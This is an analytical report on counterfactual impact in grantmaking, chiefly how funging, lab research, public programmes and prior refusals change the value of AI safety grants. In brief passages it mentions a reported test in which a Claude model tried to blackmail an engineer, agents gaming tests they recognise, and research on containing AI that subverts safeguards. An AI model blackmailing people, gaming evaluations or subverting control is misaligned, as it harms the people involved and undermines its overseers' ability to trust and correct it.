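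The inputs for p are also uncertain. In a spreadsheet of its reasoning, GiveWell starts from the same 25 percent for Burkina Faso, Chad, Togo and Nigeria. It later lowered its estimate for Burkina Faso from 60 to 50 percent, partly because the Global Fund's malaria budget had levelled off while needs were growing. The Global Fund had once moved money into the country's programme to fill a gap, which favoured a higher estimate.

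For Burkina Faso, the 25th to 75th percentile range runs from a 23 percent cut to a 64 percent cut, which puts the programme anywhere between 24 and 11 times cash. In GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique*, uncertainty about funging alone moves the estimate between 7 and 11 times cash. GiveWell's bar in mid-2024 was 10 times cash, or 8 for its top charities, so the funging adjustment could decide whether the grant cleared it.

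### Agreement and disagreement between funders

GiveWell (2021) gives its donors an example in which p is close to 1. It has $15 million to allocate. The best opportunity is a vitamin A programme that needs $5 million, and the next best is a bednet programme that needs $20 million. A donor gives $50 to the vitamin A programme. GiveWell was going to fund that programme fully anyway, so it gives $50 less to vitamin A and $50 more to bednets, which means the donor has in effect paid for nets. If both programmes are about equally good, r is close to 1 and little is lost.

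Sharing another funder's priorities doesn't always make r so high. Take the fund from the start of this report, whose five applicants scored 12, 9, 6, 5 and 2 and which could pay for the top three. If a donor who agrees with every score pays for the project that scores 6, the fund moves on to the one that scores 5, and r is 0.83. If the donor pays for the project that scores 12 instead, the fund still moves on to the one that scores 5, but r is only 0.42. In both cases, the donor and the fund together have added the project that scores 5. So r is near 1 for marginal grants, which are the ones funders find hardest to decide on. For these grants, p hardly matters. With an r of 0.83, raising p from 20 to 80 percent lowers the fraction kept only from 0.97 to 0.87.

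Disagreement makes p far more important.

| Value of the freed money (r) | Fraction kept if p is 20% | If p is 50% | If p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as this project) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0 (useless) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 (harmful) | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

r can be near zero even when the other funder spends carefully. An evaluator who cares only about catastrophic risks from AI might count money freed for Macroscopic's animal welfare grants, or for the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI's effects on young people, as worth almost nothing, although the people spending it would disagree. For that evaluator, a grant is four times as valuable when p is 20 percent as when it is 80 percent.

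If the freed money would do harm, r is negative, and a grant to a good project does harm overall once p exceeds 1/(1 − r), which is two-thirds when r is −0.5. Global health funders can mostly ignore this, but AI safety funders can't, because they disagree about whether some of the field's own spending has made AI more dangerous. In a forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, commenters argued over a past grant to OpenAI. One thought the money itself had sped up AI development very little, but that the skilled people who went to work there mattered more. Another was inclined to rate the grant as even more harmful if that was right. A third thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research over four years. The thread is a poor source on what the grant did, but it shows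 that informed people can disagree about whether r is positive or negative.

### Completing the worked example

Our fund's grant to the researcher added 48.5 units before counting any freed money. Suppose the other funder's next-best use of $150,000 is worth 60 units, compared with 100 for her project, so r is 0.6. There was a 30 percent chance that this funder would have paid, so the freed money adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 units on average:

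48.5 + 18 = 66.5 units

The simple formula gives 88 units instead of 66.5 because it ignores two rows, the half-value version of the project and the other work the researcher might have done. The 66.5 figure is still slightly incomplete, because some of the half-value versions would also use another funder's money, which our grant would free.

Counting freed money makes the grant to the stronger project clearly better than the grant to the second proposal, the unusual idea from an unknown researcher. Without freed money, the grant to the unusual idea was slightly better, adding 52 units. Another funder would have paid for that idea only 5 percent of the time, so freed money adds just 3 units, for a total of 55. The two grants are equally good if the other funder's alternative is worth 14 units, and the unusual idea is the better grant if the alternative is worth less.

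So the common advice to favour neglected projects depends on the belief that other funders would spend their freed money badly. A donor who trusts their judgement loses little by backing a project they would probably have funded anyway.

### Why r is harder to estimate in AI safety

To value the Global Fund's alternatives, GiveWell estimated that the Fund's HIV spending is 1.1 times as cost-effective as cash and its tuberculosis spending 3.2 times. It split the malaria alternatives into seven types, which ranged from 0.5 to 13.6 times. It then weighted all of these using confidential data on where the Fund had moved money between 2017 and 2019, which gave an average of 4.6 times. GiveWell considers these figures rougher than its main analyses, and GiveWell (2025) calls even its main cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". But every figure is a multiple of the same benchmark, so anyone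 who disagrees with an input can change it and see how r changes.

AI safety has no such benchmark. To compare how much risk is reduced by a method for catching deceptive models and by a briefing for legislators, an evaluator has to assume answers to most of the disputed questions. Scores from different funders aren't comparable either, since a 6 at one may be a 9 at another. In a rare published comparison, Coefficient Giving estimated that some openings for outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If an outside donor displaced Good Ventures at one of these openings, r would be between 0.2 and 0.5. But many of them are open because Good Ventures doesn't fund that kind of work, and for those p is low and r barely matters. The comparison also comes from an appeal for more donors.

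An evaluator could instead score some of the other funder's recent grants by her own criteria, but choosing which ones is difficult. The freed money will go to a grant near the other funder's bar, so scoring that funder's best-known successes would make her estimate of r too high.

The displaced funder may also save the money. Coefficient Giving is the funder an AI safety grant is most likely to displace, because of its size, and it seems to lack staff more than money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to run the call while searching for new founders. Freeing $150,000 for a funder in this position may not lead to another grant this year.

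Freed money can lose value if it isn't spent right away. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan, and it expects new donors to enter the field. Suppose freed money loses a fifth of its value each year and sits for two years. The 60 units in the worked example become about 38, and the total falls from 66.5 to 60. A funder that expects much better projects later would instead conclude that waiting makes the money more valuable, and r could then exceed 1.

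A grant may also free another funder's staff time, which may be more valuable than money to a funder short of staff. If our fund commits before Coefficient has assessed the proposal, it saves a Coefficient grantmaker's time. Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year works out at roughly $120,000 per working day, so saving two days of assessment could be worth more to Coefficient than the $150,000. His figure is an average, and the time saved on one small grant is probably worth less. The formula leaves out this effect, which disappears if both funders have already assessed the proposal.

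### Restricted grants and the grantee's own budget

Some donors try to avoid funging by restricting a grant to a named project. The restriction applies only to the grantee, so another funder can still respond by giving less. It may not even control what the grantee does. GiveWell points out that a charity that can't or doesn't want to expand the project can often offset the grant by moving its general funds to other work.

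Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of restricted donations*, models how much general funding an organisation would move out of a project after receiving a grant restricted to it. Suppose the organisation wants to divide its budget between projects in the same proportions, however donors restrict their grants. If a project normally gets a share s of the budget and receives a restricted grant of D dollars, the organisation would want to move (1 − s) × D of general funds out of the project, but it can't move more than it had already put in. Grilo also includes a factor for organisations that offset only part of a grant, which is not included in the figures below.

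Take an organisation with a $2 million budget that spends $500,000, or a quarter, on testing AI models.

| Restricted grant for testing | General funds already in testing | Amount moved out | Extra money for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| $1 million | $300,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |

In the first row, the restriction achieves nothing, because testing gains a quarter of the grant, as it would have from an unrestricted gift. The funging formula also applies inside the organisation, with p replaced by the fraction moved out. If the organisation's other work is half as valuable as testing, the grant keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63, of its apparent value. A restriction works better when the grant is large compared with the general funds in the project, and in this model it works completely for a new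 project that has none to move.

Even then, the organisation can redirect its fundraising. GiveWell lowers its estimate for Malaria Consortium, which runs the malaria medicine programme, by 5 percent to allow for such internal shifts. The cut is small because the charity has little unrestricted money relative to the programme's size. But GiveWell knows of one occasion when the charity could have applied for money for the medicine but sought it for a different programme, because the medicine was already relatively well funded.

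A grantee can promise to raise the project's budget by the full amount of the grant. This promise helps if the grantee had already published a budget. Otherwise, the donor has to take the grantee's word for what it would have spent.

Making a grant recoverable addresses the displacement of other funders' money, which a restriction can't do. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* describes about $3.2 million in recoverable grants and reallocated funds from April 2025, used to prepare malaria medicine campaigns in six West and Central African countries after a US funding freeze. US money resumed in time for the campaigns in every country except Cameroon, where GiveWell made a further grant to run the campaign. If GiveWell had paid outright for all six campaigns at the start, it could have displaced US money in five of them. Five in six is higher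 than any p in GiveWell's 2024 estimates, but the US programme had already planned to pay in all six countries, whereas the other funders an AI safety researcher has applied to have rarely planned to pay.

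## Whether labs, universities or governments would do the research anyway

A project that nobody else would fund can still add little, because someone else may be about to produce the same result. Suppose a team at an AI company is six months behind our researcher with its own method for catching models that hide their reasoning. No other funder would have paid her, so p in the funging formula is zero and her grant displaces nobody's money. But it does displace the team's work, because the team would have produced the method later without the grant.

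An evaluator can express the value of such a grant as the time gained, plus whatever differs when an outsider does the work:

value of the grant = months gained × value per month + difference from who does it

Suppose her method is useful for 25 months, until newer models make it obsolete, and is worth 4 units a month, or 100 units in total. The table shows what the grant adds under four assumptions about a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models). Unlike the earlier example, it leaves out the other work she might do.

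| What a lab does without the grant | Value without the grant | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Never develops the method | 0 | 100 |
| Publishes it 18 months after she would have | 28 | 72 |
| Publishes it 6 months after she would have | 76 | 24 |
| Develops it 6 months later and keeps it private | 38 | 62 |

In the last row, the method is assumed to be worth half as much when only one company has it. Gaining six months is still worth 24 units, and the other 38 come from publication. If an evaluator sees a 70 percent chance that a lab publishes the method within six months and a 30 percent chance that no lab ever develops it, they would credit the grant with about 47 units.

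A lab can also have advantages over an outside researcher. It can test the method on models that nobody else has and build it into a product within weeks, while a year might pass before anyone uses the outsider's paper.

When a grant funds research that a lab would have done anyway, it can free the lab's researchers for other work, much as it can free another funder's money. If the lab's team reads the grantee's paper and moves on to its next safety project, the grant deserves some credit for that project too, but it deserves no extra credit if the company moves the team to product work. Labs have little reason to announce unfinished research, so the grantee and the lab may both complete the same project without knowing it. The second version then serves as a check on the first, which is useful but usually less valuable than a new result.

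### What frontier labs would do themselves

AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for some safety research. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, leaks their data or deletes their files, so a lab that makes its models more reliable can sell more. If that is right, a philanthropist who pays for the same research speeds it up by a few months at most. This argument is strong only to the extent that the research also improves the product.

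In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant for outside research, OpenAI claims an advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It says it devotes much of its internal effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It wants independent teams to explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas, and concedes that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of inquiry. This at least indicates that one of the largest labs doesn't expect to do all the research itself. However, it is the company's own description, with no figures for staff or publications by topic, and OpenAI benefits if others pay for part of the work.

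Research on training methods is the work a lab is most likely to do anyway. A better way to make a model follow instructions immediately improves the lab's product, and outsiders usually can't test one at full scale. One exception is a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the grant pays for Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer solutions.

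The Stanford team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every lab will have a commercial reason to take over the work, and the grant's value will lie in having produced the method before a lab would have found it. The grant could bring the method forward by years, because the idea came from outside the labs. A funder who thinks AI development is already too fast would have to count the faster training against the grant.

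The evidence on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is mixed. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the US defence research agency, lists interpretability among the problems that industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Yet several frontier labs have interpretability teams and publish their results. Labs may be studying some interpretability questions and neglecting others. DARPA wants methods that can explain why a system failed after a long series of actions, without any access to its internals. Labs need such methods less than customers and regulators do, because labs can look inside their own models. A grant for these methods therefore probably brings results forward by more than a grant for research on a model's internals. However, DARPA had a programme to justify, and most of the neglected needs it describes are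 military.

A lab can't provide an external audit of itself, however much it spends. Most of what an audit grant pays for is therefore independence, and getting the audit done sooner hardly matters. A lab could, however, write its own versions of the tests that auditors use. Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators now use on frontier models before release. Without it, each lab would probably have built something similar, but outsiders would have found it hard to compare the results. Coefficient also supports Epoch AI, which collects public data on computing power and trends in AI models. Coefficient says companies have such figures for their own models but often have little commercial incentive to publish them. It picked both examples to show donors its successes, so they aren't a fair sample of its grants.

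Labs seem least likely to do conceptual theory. For example, the Alignment Project is funding a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. A lab with a product to release may not get to this for a long time, if ever, so a grant could produce results much sooner. But getting results sooner is valuable only if they are useful. Labs ignore some theory because it has no customers and some because it doesn't work. A funder that looks for neglected research will receive proposals of both kinds, so the evaluator still has to judge the theory.

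Another reason to doubt that labs will cover the whole field is that some safety research would slow them down or embarrass them. A company has little reason to pay for a study that might show that its main safeguard fails, or that a slower release would have prevented an accident. OpenAI made a similar but milder point when it wrote that independent teams should explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

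This reply doesn't show that labs suppress all awkward findings. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had tried to blackmail an engineer in an artificial test. But outsiders see only what labs publish and can't count the studies that labs never began. An evaluator could instead ask whether a lab would let its own staff publish the least flattering result the project might produce. If not, the table's first or last row is the better guide. The evaluator also has to check that an outsider can do the work, since a study of an unreleased model needs the cooperation of the company it might embarrass.

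AI systems that do research could shorten all these delays. If they cut the lab's delay in the table from 18 months to 6, the grant's value falls from 72 units to 24, although her project is the same. Outsiders can also use such systems to finish sooner, but a lab has more computing power and gets its newest models first. The effect should be largest for projects that labs neglect because they are short of staff, and smaller for research they would rather avoid, since automation gives them no new reason to do it.

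US public funders are already preparing for automated research. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* contains the second research agenda for AI Forge, which includes controlling autonomous research and development and checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. For a three-year grant, the assumption about automation may matter more than any other input, and it is among the hardest to check.

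### What universities leave undone

A professor may start a safety project without a grant, as some of the French hospital researchers did with their own projects. But her existing grants commit her students to other subjects, and teaching takes much of her week. Journals and conferences reward new results, so she has little reason to repeat someone else's experiment, maintain a shared tool or write up a method that failed. A younger colleague who needs publications before a tenure decision will avoid a problem that might take five years.

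Funders' terms suggest what universities lack, because they show what a funder expects to have to pay for. GovSignals, a company that runs the website for AI Forge, published the programme's answers to applicants in *About AI Forge*. These answers allow a team to spend its award on postdoctoral salaries, student stipends and course buyouts, which release a professor from teaching. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of her time on the project. The first round capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead but excluding cloud computing, which teams estimate separately. The Alignment Project also offers computing power, for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

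A funder can ask which of these limits its grant would remove. Suppose a professor would give the project to a new doctoral student a year from now. Paying a postdoc to start today would gain 12 months, or 48 units in the example. If she already has a student but no available computer can run the experiment, a grant for computing power could be worth the full 100 units, while a grant for a salary would gain nothing.

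Computing power may become easier to find, at least in Britain. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That figure depends on whose prices Nvidia used. If much of the computing power reaches universities, grants to them should shift toward paying for people's time.

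Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, aims its calls for proposals mainly at academics. In February 2025 it announced 27 projects under a $10 million programme for AI safety, an average of about $370,000 per project. In 2026 it ran three calls, on the science of trustworthy AI, on interpretability and on the safety of many AI agents acting together. All three had closed by August. The foundation planned to decide on the first two in the summer, but by November 1 it had announced no awards from any of the three.

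Each of these calls makes it more likely that a university group will work on the topic, which reduces what another grant on the same topic adds. Other funders could work out by how much from a list of the projects Schmidt funds. Until Schmidt publishes one, they know which subjects it asked about but not which questions it is funding.

### Public programmes

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 full applications and funded 60, with awards between £50,000 and £1 million. The backers include public bodies (research agencies in Britain and Canada and an Australian government department), companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and private donors (Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF).

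The average award was about £450,000. At that size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later £12 million accounts for the other 27. OpenAI's £5.6 million share was enough for about 12. The company stressed that its grant didn't create a new programme and only increased the number of already vetted projects that UK AISI could fund. This is an unusually clear case of money paying for marginal grants, though it would be less clear if UK AISI could have found the £12 million elsewhere. None of the announcements cover that possibility.

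It is also unclear how much of the £27 million is new money for AI safety, because the announcements give an amount only for OpenAI. The total includes all of AISTOF's contribution, which would otherwise probably have gone to other safety projects, since AISTOF gives only to AI safety. It also includes all of OpenAI's £5.6 million, which the company might otherwise have kept or spent on product development.

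The 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't get an award would have cost roughly £18 million at the average award size. A private funder that receives one of them knows that expert reviewers have examined it in full and that the most obvious public funder has turned it down. The applicant may be able to share the reviews. Some of the 41 will have been rejected for good reason, but a private funder could extend the programme with little of its own staff time by starting with them.

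An estimate of the chance that a government will fund research has to include the chance that a promised programme doesn't happen. In its February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised another public funding round for that summer. By August, UK AISI said on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A funder who turned down a theorist in March because public money was due in the summer would have made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

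The payment terms of public grants can also exclude some researchers. UK AISI planned to pay grantees monthly in arrears, after they reported on milestones, and to pay in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but an independent researcher without savings may not be able to. She might need a small private grant before she could accept the public one.

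AI Forge is the main US programme in this area. DARPA and the National Science Foundation set it up with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its first agenda, in June 2026, contained 15 research challenges on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, and several overlap with what AI safety donors fund. One is how to contain an AI agent whose goals may differ from its operator's. Another is about tests that capable agents can game because they learn that they are being tested.

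Narrow eligibility rules limit which researchers the US government would now pay to do such work. Only US universities and military academies can apply, which excludes independent researchers and non-profits. Only a citizen or permanent resident can lead a team. Each university may submit one abstract per round, so a professor at a large computer science department must first compete with her own colleagues.

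By late August 2026 AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. The second round was due to take abstracts until November 6 for one-year awards of about $1.5 million. So far the programme has probably displaced very little private money. If its projects go well, it may increase demand for private money, because professors who hired people for 12 months will want to keep them.

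Its organisers want university teams to show that the problems are solvable, so that frontier labs have reason to invest in taking the work further. DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, said that some of this research is hard to pursue in a company or a university alone, because it needs the scale of one and the depth of the other. If he is right, neither would have done it soon, and the grants will make it happen much sooner. The plan assumes that labs will pay for research once someone has shown that it works, which is most plausible for methods they can sell to the defence department.

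Private money has also come before public money. Coefficient Giving funded early work at Redwood Research on keeping AI systems under control even when they try to subvert the safeguards, and reports that UK AISI now does such work too. UK AISI might have started this work without Redwood's example, perhaps a few years later, in which case the early grants brought it forward by those years. A new grant for the same kind of research adds less, because a government institute is already doing some of it.

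Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research, took part in both of the year's large joint efforts. It backs the Alignment Project, and it joined Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation in the funding call on the safety of many AI agents acting together. That call offered up to $10 million in total, with smaller awards of up to $300,000 and larger ones of up to $1 million, over one or two years. When public and private funders pool their money, a rejected applicant loses several possible sources at once, so the other funders on her list matter more.

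### Public grants and private giving

A government grant to a charity "crowds out" private giving when donors respond by giving less. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used data on more than 8,000 charities and found that a charity loses about $750 in private donations for every $1,000 it receives from the government.

Andreoni and Payne traced most of the crowding out to charities putting less effort into fundraising once they had a government grant, rather than to donors feeling they had already paid through their taxes. Depending on the type of charity, reduced fundraising accounted for between 70 percent and more than 100 percent of the crowding out. The share can exceed 100 percent because, for some types of charity, donors gave slightly more in response to the grant itself.

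NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives the amounts. For every $1,000 of government grant, donors gave $41 more, but the charity cut its fundraising by $141. Each dollar of fundraising brings in more than $5, so the cut cost the charity $757 in donations, for a net loss of $716. With the $1,000 grant and the $141 it saved on fundraising, the charity still had about $425 more to spend on its work.

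Other research finds less crowding out, or none. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed lower private giving where government support was higher. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concluded that there is little evidence for the effect. Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. A grant to one charity gives that charity a reason to stop asking for money, while higher government spending in general does not. The 75 percent figure comes from one large sample and may not hold elsewhere.

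It probably overstates the loss to AI safety. A household that never receives a charity's appeal may spend the money on a holiday, but an AI safety group raises money by applying to a few specialised foundations. If the group wins £450,000 from the Alignment Project and skips the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round, the Fund can give to another safety project. The group may lose most of what it would have raised, but the field keeps much of it. How much depends on whether the foundation's next choice is nearly as good, which is the same question as the value of r in funging.

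Charities also partly control the crowding out that happens through fundraising. Andreoni and Payne suggested that governments could require charities to match some of a public grant with new private donations. A private funder can simply ask a group that has just won public money what it would do with more. If the group had planned to hire three people and the public grant pays for one, it still needs funding for the other two, even if it has stopped applying.

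### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay for outside safety research through several channels, and the OpenAI Foundation may become the largest. As of November 1, 2026, the Foundation had no application route for AI safety work, so a grantmaker can't assume that it will fund an applicant it has never approached, however large its budget. An applicant already in talks with the Foundation's staff is much more likely to get its funding, so grantmakers should ask applicants about any such talks.

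The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has been giving out money for longer. Its AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and now seems to be winding down. The fund's latest grantees, announced in December 2025, came from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant funds the non-profit SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and another funds a University of Illinois study of the hacking risk from agents. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

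These are sensible things for labs to fund. They also resemble research the labs need for their own releases, so the money may speed up the work less than it would for a question no lab has asked.

Grantees have reasons to treat company money differently from the same amount from another source, such as concern about who chooses the projects. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own association has managed the fund since. In the Alignment Project, UK AISI selects the projects, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the process. A researcher who wants to criticise OpenAI has less to fear from that arrangement than from a grant awarded directly by the company, though she may still wonder whether OpenAI would contribute to another round.

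A company's commercial interests can also shape who may apply for its funding. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, promised $5 million for safety research in September 2026. Small start-ups can apply unless they sell AI training data, which would make many of them Mercor's competitors. The restriction is probably harmless to the research, but it can exclude applicants for reasons unrelated to the quality of their projects.

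Some funders try to avoid financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. Coefficient also argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in most charity, because a group's influence depends partly on who funds it. For example, a group that lobbies for stricter rules on OpenAI would lose credibility if OpenAI paid its staff.

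When our fund displaces a company, the calculation changes if the work is worth more with independent funding. Suppose an audit of a lab's safeguards is worth 100 units with independent funding but 60 if the lab pays, because fewer people would believe a favourable result. The lab would certainly have paid (p = 1), and it will spend the freed money on something of no value to safety (r = 0). The simple funging formula gives the grant no value, but the grant adds 40 units because it makes the audit more credible.

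For mathematical theory the gap is much smaller, because a reader can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. Our researcher's project falls somewhere between the two. If she publishes her code and tests it on models that anyone can download, other people can repeat her work, and a company grant does little harm to her credibility. If her results depend on special access to a company's unreleased model, the company could end the project by withdrawing that access, even if our fund pays her salary.

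## Projects that the largest funder has declined

A grant adds the most when nobody else would have funded the project, but other funders have already examined and rejected many of those projects. Suppose Coefficient Giving has turned down the researcher who wants $150,000. A grant from our fund is now less likely to displace another funder's money, but we also have a new reason to doubt the project, because Coefficient's staff may have noticed a problem that our evaluator missed.

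If other funders could have paid for a project, our money makes a difference only when they all chose not to. To the extent that they know things we don't, their choice should lower our opinion of the project. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

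### What an evaluator can infer from a refusal

Suppose one proposal in five is good, and the large funder accepts 70 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, it refuses 6 good ones and 72 bad ones. The chance that a refused proposal is good is therefore 6 in 78, or about 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for all proposals.

Suppose the large funder excludes half of all proposals regardless of quality, perhaps because of their subject, and judges the other half as before. It then refuses 13 good proposals and 76 bad ones, so the chance that a refused proposal is good falls only to about 15 percent. If our evaluator knows that the funder refused a proposal only because of its scope, she has learned nothing about its quality, and the chance stays at 20 percent.

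| What our evaluator knows | Chance the proposal is good | Chance once she has approved it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the large funder's decision | 20% | 64% |
| It refused, and it judges every proposal on quality | 8% | 37% |
| It refused, and it excludes half regardless of quality | 15% | 54% |
| It refused for scope alone | 20% | 64% |

In the last column, we assume that our evaluator is as accurate as the large funder's and that their mistakes are independent. In practice, they read the same application and know many of the same people, so if one misses a good project, the other may well miss it too.

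Evaluators might also overestimate counterfactual impact by multiplying the average value of a proposal by the overall chance that the large funder would refuse it. In the example, suppose a good project is worth 100 units, a bad one is worth nothing, and our fund pays before the large funder has decided. The average proposal is worth 20 units and has a 78 percent chance of refusal, which gives an estimate of 15.6 units per grant. But the large funder would have paid for 14 of the 20 good projects, so only six depend on us, and the average grant adds 6 units before counting any freed money. The estimate is too high because the large funder would refuse only 30 percent of good projects, compared with 90 percent of bad ones.

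If our fund supports projects only after the largest funder has declined them, the average grant adds 7.7 units. That is slightly more than before, even though the average project is less than half as good.

Linch Zhang, who evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, described some real refusals, with details changed, in *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023). One academic proposed what the application called a new line of research. None of the fund's managers knew the field, so Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said such work was already common. In another case, a funder that had already rejected the applicant told Zhang, when asked, about serious problems with the project leader's competence. Zhang also turned people down over evidence of plagiarism or faked data, which a new donor would be unlikely to find in an application. The most common reason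 on Zhang's list was probably that the fund had paid for the applicant's earlier work and thought the results mediocre.

Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would do so, but more slowly. The manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

Zhang's caution was not always justified. In one case, Zhang was worried about an applicant's history. Another funder made the grant before Zhang could investigate, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

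Funders rarely publish their reasons for declining a project, because they may have learned them in confidence and because public criticism could deter other applicants or lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement. Stein-Perlman suggests asking the other grantmakers privately, although they may be unable to share some of what they know. A short call can still change which row of the table applies to our evaluator.

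A commenter from Manifund doubted that the problem deserved much effort. He compared early grants to investments in start-ups, where one great success makes up for many failures. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest achieve nothing, funding all of them adds 600 units. He conceded that the answer changes if the failures are worse. With two projects worth 1,000 units each and three that each do 1,000 units of harm, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. So a refusal should worry a funder more when the project could do harm, for instance by handling dangerous information badly, than when the worst outcome is a wasted stipend.

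### Why Coefficient Giving declines projects

In late 2024 Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The fact that it had declined someone, he wrote, "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Very often, he said, the staff thought the work was good but believed another organisation should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

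He was right that an outsider can't tell from a refusal why the funder refused, but the refusal is still evidence about quality unless the funder chooses at random. In the invented example, if the large funder excluded nine proposals in ten regardless of quality, a refused proposal would have a 19 percent chance of being good, almost the original 20. The more common such exclusions are, the weaker the evidence. Coefficient has never published what share of proposals it excludes this way. The share could be considerable for applicants who want $150,000, since Coefficient is short of staff and large funders have difficulty evaluating small grants.

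Some exclusions come from the donors. In 2024 Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would not enter new ones for now. Berger's announcement gave only one example of work that Good Ventures would not support, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Readers asked for a full list and began compiling their own, which included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Muehlhauser later confirmed that Good Ventures also didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy", which makes it hard for applicants near them to tell another funder why they were refused.

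Oliver Habryka argued that the donors' public reputation had driven these decisions. He is a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and also runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding every Lightcone programme except LessWrong, so he was a party to the dispute.

Moskovitz replied that talk of "PR risk" was too narrow, because each controversial grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He felt responsible for what his grants paid for, and didn't want to discover he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He said he would welcome other donors funding research on digital minds, and that he was fully occupied with AI safety.

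Whichever motive mattered more, Good Ventures ruled out whole areas without judging each project in them, so the bottom row of the table is the closest fit. The fit is imperfect because Moskovitz also said that the cuts fell where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. An area's exclusion is therefore weak evidence that one thoughtful donor doubted its value, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between two projects in that area.

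Habryka also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff had to stay on good terms with their main donor, Good Ventures, so he expected their estimates to be least accurate on subjects where it had strong views about reputation. If he was right, even a refusal that staff sincerely attributed to quality might partly reflect the donor's preferences. Muehlhauser disagreed with much of Habryka's account. He said that staff often disagreed among themselves about grants and that his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors. Outsiders can't check either man's account without seeing the staff's evaluations.

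Other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises may also fund a project that Good Ventures has declined. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, but Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. Coefficient Giving reports that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million. That was about a fifth of its total across all causes, though the figure may include gifts that the donors would have made without its advice.

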